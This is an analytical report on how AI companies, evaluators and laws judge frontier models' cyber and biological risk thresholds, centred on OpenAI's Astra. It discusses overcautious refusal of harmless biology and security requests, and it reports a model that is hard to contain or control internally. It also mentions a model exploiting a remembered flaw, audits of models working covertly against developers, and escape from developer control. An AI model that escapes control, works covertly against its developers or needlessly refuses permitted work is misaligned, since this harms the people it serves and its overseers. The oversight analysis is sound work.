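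OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, a security company, ran the first two tests in this table, and OpenAI ran the others.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Attacks on software components like those in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
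| Working out how programs function without their source code, best of four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |

OpenAI had less confidence in Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that to take control of the program. The score therefore partly measures memory of old flaws.

The most important evidence came from longer tests on a browser and an operating system. The Critical threshold concerns exploits made without human help, so OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra and check its findings but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself on parts of the problem. It had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release and asked Astra to adapt the attack,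 which took another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

Irregular's results were less clear-cut. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that let anyone read and change data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI may have given Astra more time and computing power, or the two companies may define "hardened" differently.

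On 1 September, OpenAI declared the Critical threshold met, although there was a reasonable case against doing so. The threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, OpenAI's experts had tested two in depth, and an outside tester had found no success against the best-defended targets. I think OpenAI made the better judgement. Breaking a current browser and a hardened operating system with almost no human help is very close to what the threshold describes, and waiting for a dozen more examples would have delayed the decision without adding much evidence.

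The product that went on sale two days later was far more restricted than the version OpenAI had tested to reach its verdict. The default version completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit proving that a flaw is real, compared with 92% for Astra with Daybreak Blue access.

At release, OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Its own searches had found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it then worked to block those jailbreaks. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* raised the question of whether these precautions would be enough for stronger models that work longer and more independently.

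### Why Astra stayed at High in biology

OpenAI kept Astra at High in biology, where the evidence was weaker both for and against that classification. The company used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge to judge whether the model could help a novice. Astra scored above the warning level on three, but OpenAI suspected that two of those three had become too easy to be informative. It called the High classification precautionary and said further laboratory studies might change it.

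One of the passes depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra answered 63% of the questions on tacit knowledge correctly, below the warning level of 80%. But it refused many of them, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer so that safety training cannot make a model look less capable than it is. That raised the score to 90%. A version that never refused would probably score between 63% and 90%.

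For the Critical threshold, OpenAI tested whether the model could predict how biological designs would behave, because it regards novel design as one of the main bottlenecks for an expert. Where OpenAI also used a version of the model that refuses less often, the table gives the better of the two scores.

| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells would assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
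| How mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a bacterial virus and its host evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra reached none of the warning levels, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. On the virus shells, Astra did no better than Sol. These results are reasonable evidence that Astra lacked this skill, but OpenAI called all four levels preliminary and said three were difficult to set. It based three of the levels partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

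SecureBio's findings were a little more worrying. Astra had the highest score SecureBio had seen on the Virology Capabilities Test. It also produced the first answer to earn full marks on a task about evading DNA suppliers' checks, although reviewers doubted the approach would be efficient or reliable in practice.

A low score can also reflect a bad test. Astra scored 0% on an OpenAI test of which of five proteins would bind to a target, while its predecessor, Sol, scored 7.6%. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because some versions of its models had inferred from a label in the test software that only one answer was right. The 0% is therefore weak evidence that Astra has less knowledge of proteins than Sol.

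### One missing step

Anthropic and OpenAI each judged that a model had not crossed the threshold for advanced biology because it did something badly. Critics of such verdicts argue that they are too easy to reach when the threshold is a finished weapon. Testers need evidence about every step from the first idea to the weapon's release to show that a model has crossed that threshold, but they need only one step that the model can't do or that nobody has tested to conclude that it hasn't. There will always be such a step, because nobody can safely test the whole process.

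The effect is large even when the assessors are honest. Suppose a weapon requires seven steps, and the assessors are 90% sure that the model can handle each one. If their doubts about the steps are independent, the chance that it can handle all seven is 48%. Assessors who are 90% sure about each step will therefore answer no when asked whether the model has "more likely than not" crossed the threshold.

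This reasoning is correct when a step is necessary and the attacker has no other way to complete it, because one failure then prevents the weapon. It is much less convincing when a person could do what the model cannot. Anthropic treated the model's poor strategic judgement as strong evidence that it had not reached CB-2, but a well-resourced team of scientists may have plenty of judgement and need help with something else. The test for CB-2 is whether the model can replace a rare specialist, but the danger depends on what the team and the model can do together.

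Placing the burden of proof on the company can correct for this bias. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, an untested step would have been a reason for more safeguards, because the company could not have shown that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. In the Mythos 5 decision, Anthropic found that the model had not crossed CB-2 and added safeguards at its own discretion. Another company could have reached the same verdict and added none. One proposed remedy is to set warning levels at earlier steps that testers can measure.

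The problem is smaller for cyber thresholds because testers can run most of an attack on their own computers. Even there, OpenAI could have cited the failures on fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests as the missing step, but it chose not to.

### What precaution costs

Treating every doubtful case as dangerous places much of the burden on people doing useful work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi found that Fable 5's classifiers sent users to an older model, Opus 4.8, for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. Anthropic chose broad coverage to launch sooner and promised to make the classifiers more precise later. Opus 4.8 scored 47% on the Virology Capabilities Test against 56% for Mythos 5, so for many questions the loss was probably modest. It would be greater for researchers whose questions test the limits of the older model.

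SecureBio measured this trade-off for Astra with a set of harmful and harmless biology requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Astra therefore answered about half as many harmful requests as Sol but refused almost five times as many harmless ones.

Whether that change is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is harmful and real requests resemble those in the test. Out of a million requests, the change would stop about 17 more harmful ones and block about 37,000 more harmless ones. It would be worthwhile only if an average harmful answer did more than 2,200 times as much damage as an average unnecessary refusal. Serious help with a contagious weapon would plainly do that much damage, but a fact that anyone can find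 in a textbook would not.

Blocking security work can increase risk. A defender who finds a possible flaw often needs a working exploit to prove that it matters and to decide what to fix first, and the default version of Astra almost never provides one. Axios reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses. Large security teams can apply for Daybreak Blue, but a small organisation with one overworked technician may never apply. OpenAI also warned that its monitoring could interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

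### The zone of ambiguity

Precaution also weakens the public case for action. Anthropic coined the phrase "zone of ambiguity" for when a model has clearly approached a threshold but tests can't show whether it has crossed it. The company had once hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it added safeguards to models it could not show were dangerous. A rival has little reason to accept the same burden when the company asking it to says it isn't sure the model is dangerous.

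Once the safeguards are in place, the developer also has less reason to find out whether they were necessary. Anthropic says it may do a less detailed analysis of whether a model has crossed a threshold if the protections required above that threshold are already in place. That is a sensible use of a company's time, but it means the question can stay open. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, and fourteen months later it still called the same classification precautionary for a far stronger model. A government deciding whether to require such safeguards of every developer needs to know more than that the classification is precautionary.

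The approach has been affordable so far because the safeguards have not been too expensive. Anthropic found that ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost, but doubts that this will hold for higher levels. It cites a RAND report's judgment that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". As protection becomes more expensive, F, the harm from a false alarm, rises, and the expense is justified only at a higher probability of danger. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a 10% probability of danger is enough to justify the safeguards. If protection becomes so expensive that the two mistakes are equally bad, the company should wait until danger is more likely than not, and today's tests may be unable to show when that point has been reached.

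## Who makes the decision and who can check it

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The staff who test the model give the group a Capabilities Report with the scores and any doubts about the tests. The group can also ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study. OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment," so no single score is decisive.

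If the model is over the threshold, staff write a second report on how someone could still cause severe harm with the planned product and how well each safeguard works. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, including how much remaining risk to accept.

The advisory group has little power of its own. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair and can make decisions without the group. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse leadership's decisions, and one of its committees can review them and demand reports, but the framework doesn't require the board to approve a release in advance.

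In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reorganised the staff who prepare the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denies. Nobody disputes that different senior people now lead on cyber and on biology, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. Constantin worries that no single team has the whole picture. One practical danger is that the people responsible for each area might apply "cannot rule out" differently.

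Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the decision rests with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Internal experts first draft a Risk Report, and colleagues criticise it. The two executives then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models it covers. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members elect some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company.

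A Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Trust only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers already create. Requiring approval in that case is sensible, because a company can nearly always point to a reckless competitor. But neither body has to approve a judgement that a model falls short of a biological threshold, even when it is a close call.

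Anthropic also gives its staff some ways to check the decision. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and anyone can report a suspected breach anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

Google DeepMind publishes less about who decides. Before launching a model that has reached a critical capability level, it reviews a safety case, which is a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) mentions "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" without naming the people who make them. The February 2025 version of the framework did name some possible approvers, including an internal AGI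 Safety Council.

### The conflict of interest

All three companies judge their own models against thresholds they wrote, using tests they chose, and will earn money from a release. This conflict of interest can bias the result even if everyone is honest. If a risk estimate is the product of four uncertain numbers, and an analyst who hopes the model will be released lowers each by 20%, the estimate falls by 59%, although each choice looks reasonable by itself.

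A company can also change the threshold while it is judging a model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August 2026, while it was still deciding whether Astra was Critical. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI ultimately applied the old wording and ruled against its commercial interest. Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 is more awkward for the company because it came weeks before the Mythos 5 verdict and probably changed the outcome.

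The companies reply that nobody else has the expertise or the access to do this work. They have the unreleased models, the versions that rarely refuse requests, and the people who know how to get the best performance out of them. They also argue that they can't publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

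The Astra decision supports this reply. OpenAI's own experts used the model to produce working attacks, while Irregular saw no successful attacks against a fully hardened target. A regulator with only Irregular's results would have had a weaker case than OpenAI did for declaring the model Critical.

But this is a better argument for letting companies run the tests than for letting them judge the results alone. Drug companies run most of the trials of their own drugs, but a regulator decides whether the drugs can be sold. Anthropic seems to accept the point in principle, since its policy says that the best long-term arrangement is probably for third parties to decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough.

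### Testing by invitation

The UK's AISI is a government research body, not a regulator. It tests models that companies share with it and publishes some of the results, as it did when Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step cyber range. It can embarrass a company or warn the government, but it cannot block a release.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reports that outside assessors received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI also lists both governments' institutes among the organisations it works with.

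Early access gives testers more time to find problems, and the company more time to fix them, than testing only the finished product. But an agreement to share a model doesn't give the government a say in what happens next. Neither does a more recent federal initiative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This differs from a licence, which a government can refuse.

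Private evaluators have worked on similar terms. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered offensive cyber skills, the feasibility of plans for laboratory work, deception, and long autonomous tasks. The scope varies by model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage. When an announcement describes a model as "externally tested", readers therefore need to check what the tests covered.

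Evaluators themselves have warned people not to read too much into their involvement. The best known, METR, is a nonprofit that has assessed models for several leading companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Tests of a finished model also miss problems that occur earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Some risks depend more on the company than on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. Outsiders can't assess that through the customer interface.

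METR tried a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies shared their most capable internal models with METR, including the models' raw written reasoning, along with non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could keep their non-public information out of the public report, but they could not veto METR's opinions.

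### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares them to bank examiners, whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is somewhat too favorable, because a bank can't decide to stop having examiners.

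METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified if it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

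METR's first large publication after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, although three weeks earlier it had described only narrow categories for redaction. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster.

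METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know that a competent outsider saw the evidence, and they know what it concluded. But they can't check the reasoning, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), contains the clearest published disagreement between a company and its assessor. Anthropic's report, published in August, covered the danger of AI automating its research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR, a well-informed outsider, was more cautious than Anthropic about whether a threshold had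 been crossed, and the same kind of question arises for cyber and biological thresholds.

Nothing comparable is required for biology. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model could cross both biological thresholds without triggering this requirement, although the Trust may request a review at any time. Anthropic uses outside evaluators with relevant skills, including SecureBio, but gives them less access and more limited publication rights than it gives METR.

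Access alone is not enough. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, says it is also important that evaluators have expertise and that others can repeat their tests, according to EconoTimes. Tests are hard to repeat when the evidence is confidential, because a second team would need the same access to find out whether the first had made a mistake.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, after Anthropic said it would admit embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outsiders "employee-like access". OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, naming four organisations.

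| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its priorities within one agreed training run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid; no results on internal-only models |
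| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These assignments concern how models behave and whether safeguards work during training and internal use, which matters after the Hugging Face breach. None of them involves checking a verdict on cyber or biological capability, so an outsider will learn little from them about whether OpenAI was right to keep Astra at High in biology.

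Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members, decides on requests for further access and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It may test at least one internal-only model but is not allowed to publish anything about it, so its published findings will cover only the weaker models already on sale.

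OpenAI's agreement with Apollo rules out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another rule, under which Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a cyber test ended early because the computing budget ran out. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the records, Apollo may say only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and that the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

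Critics think the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's terms allow substantive conversations without OpenAI's involvement only with employees on an approved list. Von Arx values such conversations because employees can tell assessors what the assessors are missing. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

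OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but he says it does not meet Altman's commitment. He finds it plausible that the programme satisfies what OpenAI promised under the White House Accord, which suggests that the Accord requires little.

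The pilot was in dispute within three weeks. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described the right to publicly explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. This episode supports that view, because a narrow assessment is less misleading when readers know its limits.

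Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can bring complaints to it. This may be the most useful term, although it gives the public nothing directly. The committee reviews OpenAI leadership's decisions, and it will now have some evidence that the leadership has not filtered. If OpenAI commissioned an assessment of a cyber or biological verdict on the same terms, the board would have an independent basis for reversing that verdict.

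### Staff who disagree

Employees are the only people outside the leadership who can routinely see how a company reaches its verdicts, so how freely they can speak affects every other check. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

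The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the investigation found. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Whichever side is right, a colleague who watched this happen has reason to be careful with assessors. The rules OpenAI adopted five weeks later, with approved lists and formal confirmations, make it clearer what staff may say but also reduce how much assessors will hear. Mowshowitz notes that former OpenAI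 safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

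"Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, some of them have seen evidence the companies remove from their public reports. If models stay internal for longer, a check that begins at release, or that bars assessors from publishing on internal models, will cover less of the danger.

### What the laws require

Three laws require large developers to do, in some form, what they used to do voluntarily. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can comply.

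SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

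This definition suits biological weapons better than cybercrime. If a ransomware gang directs a model through an attack that does $2 billion in damage, the attack may fall outside the cyber category because the gang supervised the model. Ten attacks that each do $200 million in damage would do the same total harm, but none would reach the limit for a single incident. Ordinary crime of this kind accounted for most of the added harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimate for Mythos Preview.

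Companies also restate the definition in their own terms. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to "greater than 50 fatalities" and leaves out serious injuries, although it presents the phrase as an example, not a limit. An attack that killed ten people and badly injured a hundred would meet California's definition but not OpenAI's phrase. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but the company may still have one for legal purposes, because the policy says that separate compliance documents cover statutory definitions.

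Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses its thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it uses outside evaluators. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. It must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, which gives the state some information about models that have not been released. The developer may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

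California's SB 53 doesn't set the capability threshold. The state can fine a developer for breaking the developer's own framework, so a company that promises less is less likely to be fined. SB 53 also protects safety staff from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't include private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

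The legislature's version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with requirements close to those in California's law. New York's law sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

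The EU's Code requires more detail. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and state in advance what would make a risk acceptable. They must send a full report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. They must have independent external evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI's framework, which serves as its public summary under the Code, says only that the company "may" seek outside input.

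| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, in measurable terms |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
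| Power to take a model off the market | No | No | Yes |

For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, a fine of 3% of turnover is $600 million, or 600 times a $1 million fine. The smaller fine would matter little to a company deciding whether to spend $100 million on safeguards, though the publicity of a lawsuit might matter.

### An early dispute under SB 53

A complaint against OpenAI in early 2026 showed how hard it can be to hold a company to its own framework. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High for cyber. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misbehavior by models at that level before the company uses them internally on a large scale. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place.

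OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The framework's column of required safeguards contains no such condition, but the column that describes the risk mentions long-range autonomy in explaining how a model might get around OpenAI's monitoring.

I find the Midas Project's reading more natural, because a reader would look for the requirements in the column that lists them. But OpenAI wrote the text, applied it and then explained what it had meant. The Midas Project couldn't take the question to court, since only California's attorney general can seek penalties under the law.

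### Who can overrule a company

OpenAI's board can reverse its leadership's decisions, and Anthropic's board and Trust can refuse approval where it is required. Outside the companies, the European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model in the EU. California and New York can punish a developer afterwards. AISI and the private evaluators can publish what their agreements allow.

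OpenAI and Anthropic made the decisions on Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex, Mythos 5 and Astra themselves, and neither has described a board or regulator reversing one. The absence of reported reversals is weak evidence that the checks don't work, because the company chose to add safeguards in each case. An overseer would have had more reason to step in if a company had declared a borderline model safe and released it without added safeguards.

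So far, outsiders have had more influence through publicity than through formal power. METR's report on Anthropic's research had no legal force, but according to NPR, it prompted calls for new regulation within days. The influence of publicity depends on whether assessors are free to publish conclusions the company dislikes and whether readers can see enough of the evidence to believe them.

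## Proposals for more transparent and consistent judgements

Most people who want to check a company's verdict have only the report the company publishes with the model. Some proposals would add more evidence to those reports. Others would require companies to commit to a response before they see a result, or to set out their whole argument so that critics can find its weak points.

### A checklist for test results

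A company can publish a test score and leave out almost everything a reader needs to interpret it. To prevent this, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for written tests of chemical and biological skill. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. The criteria cover the threat model behind a test, how the test was built and graded, how the model's capabilities were elicited, the results, the human scores used for comparison and the company's conclusions.

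Under one criterion of the standard, a report should state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether the testers chose those scores before running the test. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score would only be a reason to test further. Under another criterion, the report should give "falsification" conditions, meaning the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. Companies should also report notable disagreements about the results and how much time staff had to interpret them before release.

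*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed available. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation or concrete falsification conditions. The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so the scores show what they chose to disclose unprompted.

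The missing details could mislead a careful reader. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its older o1, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI asked the models to pick a single correct answer to each question. When SecureBio later used the format it recommends, in which a model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models were near the highest score it allowed.

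Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did.

Many of the gaps would be easy to fill. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues tallied, 16 had been at least partly met by at least one of the three companies, so the companies could improve by copying one another. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed.

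STREAM grades how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is, so a company could earn full marks for honestly describing a useless test. The first version also covers only sets of questions, leaving out human trials and expert red-teaming, which provided much of the evidence for Anthropic's difficult verdict on Mythos 5. Scoring a report against the checklist still requires judgement. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately and then discussed their differences with a third, and in a few cases they settled a disagreement by majority vote.

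### Warning levels before the threshold

Unlike better reporting alone, intermediate warning levels would require a company to add safeguards once its model can perform individual, measurable steps of an attack. The company could then no longer use one untested step as a reason not to act.

Stelling and colleagues describe a general form for such commitments, taken from risk management in other industries. A company pairs an indicator of risk with an indicator of how well its safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set value, the safeguard indicator must reach its own set value, and the company pauses development or release until it does. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance.

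The following hypothetical warning level for biology is based on DNA assembly, a task on which models gave novices poor advice in Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial.

| Part of the warning level | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Novices fail to assemble DNA correctly |
| Trigger | With the unrestricted model, at least 12 of 40 novices assemble a harmless piece of DNA within four weeks |
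| Response | Within 14 days, the developer limits detailed help with this step to vetted laboratories |
| Check on the safeguard | Filters block at least 95% of a fixed set of test requests from other users |
| Way out | The developer may remove the limits if an outside reviewer agrees that the trial was misleading |

The developer would publish this before the trial began. If the true success rate with the model were 40%, the trial would set off the warning about 93% of the time. If it were 20%, the chance of a false alarm would be 9%. A larger trial would produce fewer missed warnings and false alarms but take longer to run.

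A serious problem with this design is that a stronger model may be on sale before the laboratory trial ends. Gupta and colleagues recommend separating preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings, and a company could respond differently to each. For example, it could impose temporary limits after a high score on a quick written test, then use the results of the laboratory trial to decide whether to keep them.

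OpenAI's canary thresholds and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already provide early warnings. The proposal would attach a specific response to each warning, so that a company could not decide after seeing the result that no response was needed. Anthropic has accepted part of the idea for AI that automates AI research, writing in its July 2026 policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections. It did not suggest this for biological weapons.

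Warning levels would have left developers less discretion in some recent decisions. For example, a suitable level would have required the extra protections that Anthropic chose to give Mythos 5, and a competitor with the same level and the same results would have had to add them too.

The design can still fail if the company picks the wrong bottleneck. An attacker who already knows how to assemble DNA gains nothing from the model's help with that step, but may gain a great deal from its help with a step the company isn't measuring. Companies would also have to keep replacing tests that become too easy, because a warning that every new model sets off no longer helps distinguish between them.

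### Safety cases

A warning level covers one step, while a safety case is an argument that a whole system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers are meant to maintain them from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

The simplest kind of safety case for AI is an inability argument, the claim that a model couldn't cause serious harm even if it had no safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one by listing dangerous capabilities and giving evidence that the model lacks each of them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AISI, develops a much fuller version for cyberattacks.

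The template starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. The table shows one branch from top to bottom.

| Claim | What supports it | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
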